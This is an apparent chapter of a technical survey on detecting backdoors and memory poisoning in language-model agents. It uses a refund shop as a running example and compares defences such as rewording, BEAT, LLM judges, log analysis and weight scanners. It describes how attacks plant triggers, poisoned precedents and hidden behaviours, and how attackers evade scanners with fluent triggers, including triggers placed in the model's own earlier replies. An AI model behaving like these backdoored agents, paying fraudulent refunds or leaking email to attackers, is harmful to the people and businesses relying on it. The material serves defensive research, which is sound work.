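For the health-record agent, rewording is a useful precaution. Its accuracy on ordinary queries was 75% with rewording, no lower than without it.

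### Rewording what the store keeps

Rewording was far more effective when the memory system did it. In Gowda's test, Mem0's rewriting cut AgentPoison's retrieval success rate to zero.

This is puzzling at first because similarity is symmetric, so rewording the planted entry should harm the attacker no more than rewording the query. But Mem0 does more than paraphrase, and it may omit a phrase that is irrelevant to the content. The triggers in Gowda's simplified AgentPoison may also have been less fluent, with less meaning to preserve.

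Mem0 gave little protection against InjecMEM, whose broadly worded entries need no trigger. InjecMEM's retrieval rate was already low and fell from 0.07 to 0.05. An entry that matches queries by subject can still be retrieved after rewording.

A defender can't count on rewriting to stop triggers designed to survive it, such as the name-like ones in Wang and colleagues' *MemPoison*. Rewriting is also slow, taking about three seconds per entry, compared with less than a millisecond for storing the entry without rewriting. It doesn't detect attacks either, so the shop would be safer from an AgentPoison entry but wouldn't learn that somebody had tried to plant one.

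### Comparing replies before and after a change

A defender can check for a trigger by sending the model both the original message and a reworded version, then comparing the replies. If rewording removes the trigger, the replies should differ sharply. A common way to reword the message is back-translation, in which software translates it into another language, such as German, and back. A related test is to delete each word in turn to find which deletion changes the reply most.

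In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested back-translation and word deletion on backdoors in a chatbot's weights that make it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The triggers were fixed words, phrases and longer strings. Back-translation had an average AUROC of 0.81 to 0.96, depending on the type of attack and the set of requests. However, at a threshold that flagged 5% of messages without a trigger, it caught only 31% to 76% of the triggered ones, and word deletion caught 20% to 37%. Deleting one word often leaves enough of a longer trigger for it to work, and back-translation can leave a trigger's effect intact.

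RAP, a 2021 method for text classifiers, leaves any trigger in place, and a small change in confidence indicates a trigger, whereas back-translation tries to remove the trigger, and a large change indicates one. The defender adds a specially prepared word that lowers the classifier's confidence on ordinary text but makes little difference if a trigger already controls the result. If confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.75 on one film review and from 0.99 to 0.98 on another, the second review probably contains a trigger.

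Neither helps if the trigger isn't in the user's message. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, trained weight backdoors that respond to a word in the model's own earlier answer. The attacker first asks a harmless question whose natural answer contains that word, then makes a harmful request, and the model complies. The researchers picked an ordinary but uncommon word by hand after comparing word frequencies in three collections of conversations. The trigger isn't optimised, but it reads naturally because the model uses it in a sensible answer.

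Once the trigger word had appeared in the answer to a harmless question, 84% to 100% of harmful requests succeeded across four models and three amounts of poisoned training data. The range was 71% to 100% with back-translation and 82% to 100% with RAP. Rewording the harmless question, as back-translation does, usually leads to the same answer, including the trigger word. The lowest figures rest on a few dozen conversations each, so small differences between defences mean little.

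These rates cover only conversations in which the word appeared. Without a defence, it appeared in 22% to 65% of all conversations, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately used questions that sometimes failed to produce it. This let them check that the model still refused when the word was absent. They report that better questions produced the word almost every time.

Besides the latest message, an agent's prompt can include retrieved cases, tool output and the agent's earlier replies, and a trigger could be in any of them. A defender who rewords only what the user types will miss triggers elsewhere in the prompt.

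### Attaching the message to a request the model refuses

Yi and colleagues proposed BEAT, a test that makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like. It checks whether a message weakens the model's refusals. The steps are:

1. The defender chooses a harmful request, called the probe, that the model reliably refuses. Yi and colleagues took ten candidates and kept the one that got the most consistent replies.
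2. The defender sends the probe alone ten times and keeps the first ten words of each reply. These replies can be reused for every later test.
3. When a message arrives, the defender attaches it to the probe, sends the combined text ten times and again keeps the first ten words.
4. A small encoder turns each of these openings into an embedding, and the defender calculates the distance between the two sets.
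5. If the distance is above a threshold, BEAT flags the message.

The distance is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. With $K$ replies in each set, and embeddings $y_i$ for the probe alone and $y'_j$ for the combined text, it is

$$D=\min_{f}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(y_i,y'_j)\big),\qquad \sum_i f_{ij}=\sum_j f_{ij}=\frac1K,\quad f_{ij}\ge 0$$

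In effect, the calculation pairs each reply in one set with a reply in the other, choosing the pairs with the lowest average distance. Suppose each set has four replies, any two refusals are 0.1 apart, and any refusal is 0.9 from any compliant reply. The model refuses all four times when it receives the probe alone. If it also refuses all four times with a harmless message attached, the distance is 0.1. If it complies three times out of four with a triggered message attached, the distance is (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.7.

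Short openings work best because a model normally refuses within its first few words. Detection got worse when Yi and colleagues kept more than ten words, since the reasons a model gives for refusing vary from one reply to the next.

BEAT had an average AUROC of 0.996. At a threshold that flagged 5% of messages without a trigger, it caught every message with one. Yi and colleagues planted a fixed word, a fixed phrase and a long fixed text in Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-3.5. They also tested five published Llama 2 models whose backdoors came from poisoned human-feedback training. With fewer poisoned training examples, the backdoor became less reliable, but BEAT's AUROC stayed above 0.99 even with ten.

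The hardest trigger for BEAT was a sentence structure that required no particular words. Attaching the message to a probe changes the structure of the text, which could weaken such a trigger. BEAT's AUROC on this trigger was 0.937 with one probe and 0.965 with three, while ONION, word deletion and back-translation reached at most 0.76.

None of these triggers came from a search for fluent wording. But BEAT doesn't score wording, so it should detect a fluent trigger as easily as a garbled one if the trigger stops the model from refusing. The result for the sentence-structure trigger, which contains no odd word, gives this some support.

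### Backdoors that leave refusals alone

BEAT detects backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues' attacks make a car brake or an agent delete a patient's data, and the refund attack makes a shop pay out. None of these attacks has to change how the model replies to a harmful request.

If the shop sends the probe and the attacker's message straight to the language model, the prompt contains no planted case. The model is clean, so it refuses the probe as usual and the message passes the check. If the shop sends them through the whole agent, the agent may retrieve the planted case, but that case is an example of paying a refund, and nothing in it would lead the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. BEAT would probably also miss a weight backdoor that only adds a link to a support reply, as BadStyle's does.

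The shop could build its own version with a different probe that the agent reliably declines, such as a refund request with no order number. It would attach the suspicious text to the request and count how often the agent pays the refund. The test would have to include the store the agent retrieves from, and the shop would have to guess in advance which action an attacker wants.

The shop would also need to test the suspicious phrase separately from the facts of the request. A genuine customer's message may contain a valid order number, and attaching the whole message would then give the agent a good reason to pay.

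### Asking another model to read the text

A second language model can judge whether someone has tampered with a text. Gowda had GPT-4o-mini classify new memories as legitimate or planted. For each of three attacks, including the simplified AgentPoison, the model caught all 20 planted entries and flagged none of 50 harmless ones. With only 50 harmless entries, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

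The test was also easy because the planted entries contained undisguised commands. Gowda expects that an attacker could get past the judge with more innocent wording. OpenAI's Codex, for example, missed all of Liu and colleagues' fluent robot triggers.

Dash and colleagues tested judges and filters on a wider range of memory attacks. They call an attack strong-signal if its text contains a visible sign of manipulation, such as an instruction to remember something or a claim repeated many times. In a weak-signal attack, the text looks legitimate but contains, for example, a false fact or a made-up record of a past task. The table shows the share of attacks that each defence caught, first as its makers supplied it and then after Dash and colleagues retrained or adapted it for memory poisoning.

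| Defence | Strong signal, as supplied | Weak signal, as supplied | Strong signal, adapted | Weak signal, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 74.5% | 42.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as its judge, had the best overall results. As supplied, it flagged 1% of harmless inputs, while CommandSans flagged 45% and DataFilter 53%. It performed slightly worse after adaptation, when it caught fewer strong-signal attacks, did not catch more weak-signal ones, and flagged 2.7% of harmless inputs.

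Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because an input filter has nothing to detect in a text that looks legitimate. PIGuard's results partly contradict this. Retraining more than doubled the share of weak-signal attacks it caught, although no version of any defence caught as many as half of them. Retraining also raised PIGuard's false positive rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

The planted refund case is close to a weak-signal attack that Dash and colleagues call false precedent insertion, in which the attacker makes up a record of a successful past task. So the 42.5% is a better guide than the 84.4% to how a judge might do in the shop, but only a rough one, because none of these attacks used an optimised trigger. Such a trigger could give a judge an odd phrase to notice, or it could read so naturally that it makes no difference.

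Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, also found that existing defences were often ineffective. They tested 11 defences against several kinds of attack on agents built from 13 language models. In their memory-poisoning attack, the attacker plants malicious plans without access to the encoder's internals, so it is a weaker test of retrieval defences than AgentPoison, whose attacker can use the encoder to optimise the trigger.

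A judge that reads one entry at a time would probably also miss the planted cases in Chen and colleagues' driving attack, because each case records a correct decision.

### Comparing what the retrieved memories recommend

A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence for agent memory, does examine several entries together. Gowda describes it as a consensus check on the entries retrieved for a query. In the refund shop, such a check could compare the actions that the three retrieved cases support for the new message. If two support asking for an order number and one supports paying at once, the agent would set that one aside.

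A consensus check is most useful against a single planted entry, which detectors that search for groups can't find. It fails when planted entries fill the results, as they usually did in Chen and colleagues' tests, because the entries agree with one another. Chen and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, their attack gets past a related method that answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

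Genuine cases can also conflict. The shop may have refunded one customer immediately because the courier had admitted losing the parcel, but asked another for proof. If the agent always follows the majority, it will sometimes ignore precedents that fit the new message better.

Gowda didn't compare MEMSAD with A-MemGuard because no public implementation was available. A consensus check adds work to every query, and the work grows with the number of entries the agent retrieves, while a check made when entries are written to memory examines each entry only once. Gowda suggests that the two checks could be combined.

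### Looking for attacks in the agent's log

Many agents keep a log of the tools they use. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested whether this log alone could reveal a memory attack, without anyone reading the stored text or messages. In the attack, a poisoned document leads the agent to save a false rule about where to send certain emails. In a later session, the agent looks up the rule and sends an email to the attacker.

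If the agent can get the attacker's address only through a memory tool, it has to use that tool before it sends the email. Leong confirmed this in eight experiments, some of which had the agent share a document instead. In all 289 successful attacks, the agent looked up its memory before taking the harmful action.

A classifier trained on 19 features of the log had an AUROC of 0.99. But every session in its training data contained poisoned text, so it had learned to separate successful attacks from failed ones. The 2,520 sessions also contained only 22 different combinations of features, and a simple table of those combinations did as well as the classifier.

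The method also flagged many harmless sessions, because an assistant that looks up a colleague's address and then writes to them leaves the same trace as the attack. Across 13 models, the false positive rate ranged from 24.7% to 57.6%. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would be real. Leong also tried flagging emails to outside recipients, but that rule flagged all 129 legitimate business emails in the test. Requiring both the lookup pattern and an outside recipient still flagged 45% of them. An earlier version of the paper recommended the lookup pattern as a first filter, but Leong withdrew that advice.

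The refund agent's log would contain even less evidence, because software retrieves the similar cases and the language model never calls a memory tool. When Leong delivered planted text this way, attacks succeeded 50% to 82% of the time, and the log had no record of the agent retrieving the text.

The shop could close this gap by logging which cases the software pastes into each prompt. Leong points out that existing monitoring standards provide for such records. The logs wouldn't show whether a case was malicious, but after a fraudulent refund the shop could see which cases the model had received and remove the one responsible.

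Leong also corrected an explanation of why agents seldom retrieved the planted text from memory when it was already in their prompts. The text had not been in the memory store in those tests, but Leong had assumed that the agents didn't need to retrieve it. To check, Leong kept the prompt the same and changed only the store. The agent retrieved the text in all 108 runs when the store contained it and in none of the 108 runs when it didn't. A repeat with GPT-4.1 gave the same result.

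### Testing one refund request in four ways

The shop could test a suspicious message the same way, by changing one thing at a time. The numbers in the example below are invented.

Suppose the agent has paid a refund without checking the order, and a reviewer notices an unusual phrase in the customer's message. The shop copies the agent to a test system that can't move money and runs the same request with and without the phrase, and with and without the agent's store of past cases, 20 times each. When the store is disconnected, the shop pastes in three past cases that staff have checked, because having no examples to follow could itself change what the model does.

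The table shows how many times the agent issued a refund without checking the order.

| | Store connected | Store disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase included | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Phrase removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Removing either the phrase or the store stops the refunds, so the effect depends on the two together. If $a_{ps}$ is the share of runs that end in an unchecked refund, with $p$ and $s$ equal to 1 when the phrase and the store are present, the size of the joint effect is

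$$(a_{11}-a_{01})-(a_{10}-a_{00})=(0.70-0)-(0-0)=0.70$$

Other patterns would point to other causes:

| Phrase and store | Phrase only | Store only | Neither | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A store backdoor, a backdoored encoder, or a backdoor that needs both the weights and the store |
| 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | A weight backdoor, or a phrase that gives a real reason for a refund |
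| 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | A poisoned case that needs no trigger, or a genuine but generous precedent |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | The agent's normal behaviour |

If the refunds need both the phrase and the case store, the shop should check which cases the phrase retrieves. It can then delete the top case from the test copy and rerun the request. If the refunds stop, that case was responsible. If the retrieved cases all look genuine but are unrelated to the request, the encoder may be at fault, and the shop can repeat the test with another encoder. Replacing the language model would reveal a backdoor like *EvolvAttack*'s, which needs both altered weights and a contaminated memory.

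If the phrase works without the store, somebody should first read it to see whether it gives the agent an ordinary reason to pay, such as a customer's statement that the courier has confirmed the loss. If it doesn't, the language model itself is suspect and needs a scan. If the store has the same effect with or without the phrase, it may contain a false memory like those in *Hidden in Memory*, which influence the agent whenever their subject comes up.

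The shop should also try another unusual phrase of about the same length. If that phrase leads to refunds too, the agent may simply handle odd messages badly.

Twenty runs are enough to detect a strong effect but not to rule out a weak one. An agent that pays a refund in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of paying none in 20 runs. Gowda's text-only agent carried out the attacker's action in 20% of cases. At that rate, the chance of seeing no refunds is about 1% in 20 runs, but about a third in five runs.

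The reviewer in this example already had a phrase to test. If the reviewer had no phrase in mind, the shop could list the phrases that appear in both the message and its top-ranked case but are rare in the rest of the store. An AgentPoison trigger should be on that list if the store keeps text word for word, although nobody has tested this. Each phrase would need 40 new runs, because removing it creates a different message that must be run with the store connected and disconnected. This is practical after a suspicious refund, but too slow for every incoming message.

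## Scanning a model for a trigger before it is used

A shop that has just downloaded a language model for its refund agent has only the model's files to examine, with no suspicious message to investigate. It needs to know whether the weights contain a backdoor and, if so, what the trigger is. Scanning the weights can't reveal a backdoor in the agent's retrieval store, because that kind of backdoor leaves the weights unchanged.

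### Too many phrases to try

Suppose the trigger is five tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is

$$32{,}000^5\approx 3.4\times10^{22}$$

A computer that tested a million phrases a second would need about a billion years to finish. It would also need a way to recognise the behaviour the attacker planted when a phrase triggered it.

Image classifiers are easier to scan than chatbots. A classifier has a limited set of labels, so the scanner can assume that each label in turn is the attacker's target and use gradients to construct a trigger for it. A chatbot's target can be any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues note in *BAIT* that a seven-token reply alone has 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³¹. They tried searching for the trigger and the reply together with four gradient-based methods, but the loss oscillated and the search found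 neither. Five older detectors that they adapted to language models had an average AUROC of only 0.61.

More recent scanners narrow the search by looking for traces of backdoor training, such as memorised examples or a reply that the model completes too readily.

### The four steps of Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which takes candidate triggers from text the model has memorised.

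The first step makes the model leak text from its training. A chat model's input contains special markers, one of which shows where the user's message begins. The scanner sends only the input up to that marker. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and often reproduces a training example, including the reply. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token. Depending on the type of model and backdoor, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of the leaked texts.

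Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups texts that share many short character sequences, and keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping sequences and uses only those from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The third step cuts these fragments into runs of two, five and ten tokens. Each run is a candidate trigger $x$, which the scanner places in front of a few general prompts $p$ from a set $P$. It then computes

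$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p)+\delta L_{ent}(x,p)+\zeta L_{div}(x,p)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A low total is suspicious. The three terms are:

- **Attention**, $L_{attn}$, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In backdoored models, a trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt gives them little weight.
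- **Entropy**, $L_{ent}$, measures how uncertain the model is about each token of its reply. A trigger for a fixed reply removes most of the uncertainty. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely end the reply early or make the model repeat one token.
- **Divergence**, $L_{div}$, is the average log probability of the model's normal reply when the candidate is present, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It becomes strongly negative when the normal reply is no longer likely.

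For fixed replies, the loss weights the attention, entropy and divergence terms by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose an ordinary phrase has terms of 0.05, 2.0 and −0.10. Its loss is 0.01 + 1.20 − 0.02 = 1.19. A trigger with terms of 0.01, 0.10 and −0.87 has a loss of 0.002 + 0.06 − 0.174, or about −0.11, so it ranks far ahead of the ordinary phrase.

The attention pattern, which Microsoft lists first among its signs of a backdoor, contributes little to this ranking, which depends mostly on entropy and divergence. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so the average attention to a five-token candidate cannot exceed 0.2, and the weighted term cannot exceed 0.04.

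In the last step, the scanner tests the ten candidate triggers with the lowest loss. For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A candidate that makes the replies much more alike is overriding the questions, so the scanner flags the model if the replies' similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, changes by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, a program-analysis tool checks the code the model writes, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of code with flaws.

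Bullwinkel's team designed the scanner to work without knowing what the attacker wants, but they used different loss weights and a different final test for each of the two kinds of backdoor. A shop that didn't know which kind to expect would have to run both versions, and might still miss a backdoor that made its agent pay refunds too easily.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and it detected 36 of them (88%). It also detected five of six models that write insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely.

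The 13 clean models were only tested for fixed replies, so there is no false positive figure for the code test. This matters because one of the five code detections came from a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, but a clean model might also write insecure code when given certain code fragments.

For two of the five fixed-reply backdoors that the scanner missed, the trigger was not among the selected fragments. For the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the hostile sentence above the trigger. The model had memorised both, and text from the attacker's reply also strongly affects what the model writes next.

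The tests probably made memorisation easier than a careful attacker would. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and reply, and half of the training examples contained that trigger. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor during a model's original training. A scanner that depends on the model leaking poisoned examples may find far fewer when those examples are a tiny part of the training data.

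### Why part of a trigger can be enough

A backdoor often responds to an incomplete trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random tokens from the trigger and checked whether these still produced the hostile sentence. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to incomplete triggers. The researchers found no clear link between this responsiveness and model size or training method.

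This helps the scanner in its third step, where a run of two, five or ten tokens may cut off one end of the trigger or include a few words that follow it. It would also help a scanner that had to guess, because if two adjacent tokens of a five-token trigger were enough, the number of phrases to try would drop from 3.4 × 10²² to about a billion.

In two Llama models, the best candidate trigger shared only one symbol with the real one, yet it produced the hostile sentence every time. A scanner can therefore show that a model is backdoored without recovering its trigger. That is enough to decide whether to reject the model, but a company that has already used it needs the trigger's real wording to search its logs for past attacks.

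An attacker can train the model further on inputs that nearly match the trigger, paired with normal replies, so that only the exact trigger works. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect this to make detection harder but did not test it.

### Searching for the attacker's reply

BAIT, the scanner by Shen and colleagues, searches for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. Backdoor training repeats the same reply many times, so the model learns to predict each token of it from the ones before. Given only the reply's first token, the model may then complete the rest even when the trigger is absent.

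BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as that first token. It adds the token to 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's predictions for what comes next. For a reply that so far consists of $a_1,\dots,a_t$ and a set of prompts $X$, the average probability of the next token is

$$\bar p(a_{t+1})=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}P(a_{t+1}\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Suppose the attacker's reply is "Refund approved in full". When "Refund" is added after unrelated prompts, such as a question about the weather, a clean model's most likely next word might have an average probability of 0.2. A backdoored model might give "approved" an average probability of 0.9, then "in" 0.95. BAIT keeps several possible continuations at each step, in case the right token is not quite the most likely, and flags the model if one sequence stays highly probable whatever the prompt. It starts by pairing each of 32,000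 tokens with each of 20 prompts, which gives a feasible 640,000 combinations.

BAIT needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights, so it can scan some models that a company can access only through a remote service. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the reply, but the backdoored model must give much the same reply every time. Shen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.98 across 153 models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT also won both language-model rounds of TrojAI, a long-running backdoor-detection competition.

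*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on examples in the prompt. A model with a backdoor seems to learn another one more easily. Most of the defender's examples show correct behaviour, but in a small share a made-up signal word leads to the suspected bad behaviour. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples, while a backdoored one often copies the minority. The test needs only 10 to 20 queries and no access to the weights, but the defender must know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted, and the test does not recover the trigger.

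Both scanners did worse on the fixed-reply models that Bullwinkel's team had built. The table shows the share of backdoored models each one detected.

| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
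| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan got these results even though its examples contained the exact hostile sentence. BAIT often ranked some other sequence above the attacker's reply, so it needed a second language model to judge which sequences looked malicious. BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than groups of 6 and 12, so the counts may include an extra model in each group. The comparison also favours Microsoft's scanner, because its designers chose both its settings and the test models.

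BAIT could also wrongly flag an agent's normal command as an attacker's reply, for example if the refund agent starts every legitimate payment with the same command.

### What changes when the trigger is fluent

No one has published a test of any of these scanners on an optimised, fluent trigger. Microsoft's scanner was tested on fixed, hand-written triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context. Some of the scanner's steps are more likely than others to work against a fluent trigger.

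The leak depends on memorisation. If the attacker used the same fluent phrase in every poisoned example, the model could memorise it as readily as a string of symbols. Low perplexity doesn't hide the phrase from the scanner, which doesn't discard text for being ordinary.

A fluent trigger may be harder to identify among recurring fragments. A phrase such as "I would be grateful" also appears in genuine letters, unlike a string of symbols that recurs only in poisoned examples. The phrase would still count as a recurring fragment, but so would many harmless ones. The scanner also keeps only the largest group of leaked texts, which might contain no poisoned examples if the attacker used few of them.

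The entropy and divergence terms measure how a candidate changes the reply, so they should work equally well for fluent and odd wording. The attention term may not, because a phrase that fits into the user's sentence may receive normal attention from the words around it. However, this term has little influence on the ranking for fixed replies.

The code backdoors provide some evidence that readable wording does not by itself prevent a scanner from recovering a trigger. Their trigger was a short, readable statement of the year, and the scanner recovered most or all of it in four of the six models. However, that trigger was not optimised, and it always appeared at the start of the prompt.

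A trigger that is a writing style, like BadStyle's, is harder for the scanner to find because the poisoned examples need not share any phrase. Even if the model leaks many of them, the scanner might have no common fragment to test. An attacker could get some of the same protection by paraphrasing the trigger differently in each poisoned example.

BAIT never examines the trigger, so a backdoor with a fluent trigger should be no harder for it to detect than one with a gibberish trigger, provided the reply is fixed. It can still miss backdoors for other reasons. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT failed to detect backdoors activated by the length of the input rather than by a trigger phrase.

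### Natural phrases in classifiers

A model that only sorts texts into categories is easier to scan because the attacker's target must be one of those categories. The refund shop might use such a model to label messages as genuine or fraudulent. But ordinary words also influence the label, so a scanner that looks for words that make a model label film reviews as positive will mostly find ordinary praise rather than a trigger.

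Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, designed a score that sets such words aside. For a candidate trigger $z$ and a target category $t$, it is

$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z)$$

The first term, $M_t$, is the average probability of a text's own category minus that of the target category, after the candidate has been added. It is low when the candidate pushes texts into the target category. The second term, $C_t$, compares the change in the model's activations with the direction from ordinary texts in other categories to ordinary texts in the target category. For example, adding genuine praise to a negative review makes its activations more like those of a positive review, so the praise gets a high penalty. A trigger changes the label with less of this shift, so it gets a lower penalty. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

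In one backdoored model, the word "effective" had an $M$ of 0.241 and a $C$ of 0.327, while one word of the trigger had an $M$ of 0.798 and a $C$ of 0.100. When words were ranked by $M$ alone, lowest first, "effective" came first and the trigger word came 830th. Adding the penalty $\lambda C$ with $\lambda=50$ gave "effective" a score of 16.6 and the trigger word a score of 5.8, which moved the trigger word up to second place.

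The scanner then builds longer phrases from the 20 best candidates, adding one token at a time. With an English vocabulary of 58,000 tokens, it tests about 5.9 million phrases of up to three tokens for each category, instead of 195 trillion. This search works only if part of the trigger already scores well.

Li and colleagues tested two fixed, handwritten triggers: a rare token and a natural three-word phrase. Among 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that sorted questions into seven topics, the scanner identified 19 of the 20 backdoored with the phrase and 19 of the 20 backdoored with the rare token. It also flagged one of ten clean models. Across the 20 models backdoored with the phrase, it recovered 55 of 60 trigger tokens. ONION, which filters out odd words, detected the rare token but missed the phrase.

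The scanner needs a small set of correctly labelled examples. It took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) to scan a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version took 20 minutes and could detect the backdoor but not recover the trigger.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger made of genuine praise. When the trigger was two strongly positive words, both versions of the scanner missed all ten backdoored models. But this trigger was easier to notice in use, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, and ONION removed both trigger words.

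### Feeding a model its own replies

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a method that needs only the model's replies. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends the reply back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. The text may drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually set off the backdoor.

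Backdoors were planted in six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and 20 loops were started with each model. In the table, a detection means that a reply contained one of the planted malicious outputs.

| Model | Detections per query | Loops that set off the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 7.0% | 10 of 20 |
| Mistral | 4.3% | 7 of 20 |
| Granite-4.0 | 2.2% | 4 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.5% | 1 of 20 |
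| Phi-4 | 0.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.0% | 0 of 20 |

The rates per query are low, but a tester needs only one success, and the loops produced at least one on five of the six models. Sending the same prompt ten times exposed only Mistral, and only with a prompt about lost credentials that was already close to the trigger.

The clean version of Llama-3.2 also set off two false alarms, one because a reply mentioned surveillance cameras. It produced more alarms than the backdoored version. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain chose that limit after seeing the results.

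Their models were also unusually likely to drift towards the backdoor, because 80% of the fine-tuning examples were malicious. The triggers were readable, hand-written requests, such as asking for someone's login details. An ordinary conversation can turn to that subject, but it is much less likely to produce a particular optimised phrase. The tester must also recognise the malicious output, which is much harder when it is an unjustified refund than when it is a fixed label.

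### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a public one. If the shop has that original, it can examine what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways to do this. The most successful subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones, layer by layer, and splits the difference into its main directions:

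$$W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{original}}=\sum_k s_k\,d_k\,r_k^\top$$

Here $r_k$ is a pattern that a layer responds to, $d_k$ is what the layer adds to the model's activations in response, and $s_k$ is the strength of the effect. The method takes the strongest $d_k$ in each layer and estimates which words they would make more likely in the final output, using a "lens", a matrix that approximates the effect of all the later layers. If someone has trained the model to bring up whales after a trigger, "whale" should appear near the top of the list of these words.

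Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Fixed strings triggered three of them, and topics triggered the other two (classical music and a well-known businessman). They trained one backdoor in two ways, which gave six models, and made a second version of each model designed to hide its traces, for a total of 12 test cases. In 11 of them, a word that described the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten in a list of about 72,600.

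This is encouraging for detecting fluent triggers, because the method searches for the behaviour and worked when the trigger was only a topic. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. A real auditor would have to read the list and decide whether "whale" indicated tampering or harmless training on marine biology.

Control models showed why this judgement is hard. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal replies. When the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, the list contained words typical of refusals. In one version, those words ranked just as high in the control, so the list reflected training on refusals and was not evidence of a backdoor.

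They also tried to recover the triggers by looking for tokens that the fine-tuned layers had learned to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second among the candidates when the attacker's behaviour did not dominate the training data. It ranked just as high in the control model, which had learned to recognise the phrase but not to misbehave. A defender would therefore have to test how each candidate affects the model's replies, as Microsoft's scanner does in its last step.

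An attacker can evade each method separately. For example, comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text ranked a whale-related word first. When the attackers penalised such words during training on prompts without the trigger, the highest-ranked one fell to 8,582nd place, though the weight comparison still ranked a whale-related word first. But the weight comparison fails if the attacker reorders the model's internal units without changing what it computes, or trains only the parts that read activations. Comparisons of outputs or activations still detected the backdoor after those changes, so a careful auditor would use one of them alongside the weight comparison.

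### ToxScreen's test of trigger recovery

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the defender the suspect model's weights and the behaviour to look for, but no training data or clean copy of the model. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers, none of which had optimised wording, included a single token, a fixed phrase, various names for one politician, a style of slang, and the presence of a certain person as a topic.

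Gradient-based searches, including GCG, never recovered a trigger. They found other strings that made the models misbehave, much as they would in a clean model.

A simple look-up did better. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on roughly 150 prompts, then ranked them by how often each produced the attacker's behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Because they had put the trigger in the list themselves, the test measures how well a defender could recognise a trigger among other candidates, not how well they could find one. Trying every token in the vocabulary would be enough for a single-token trigger, but not for a phrase.

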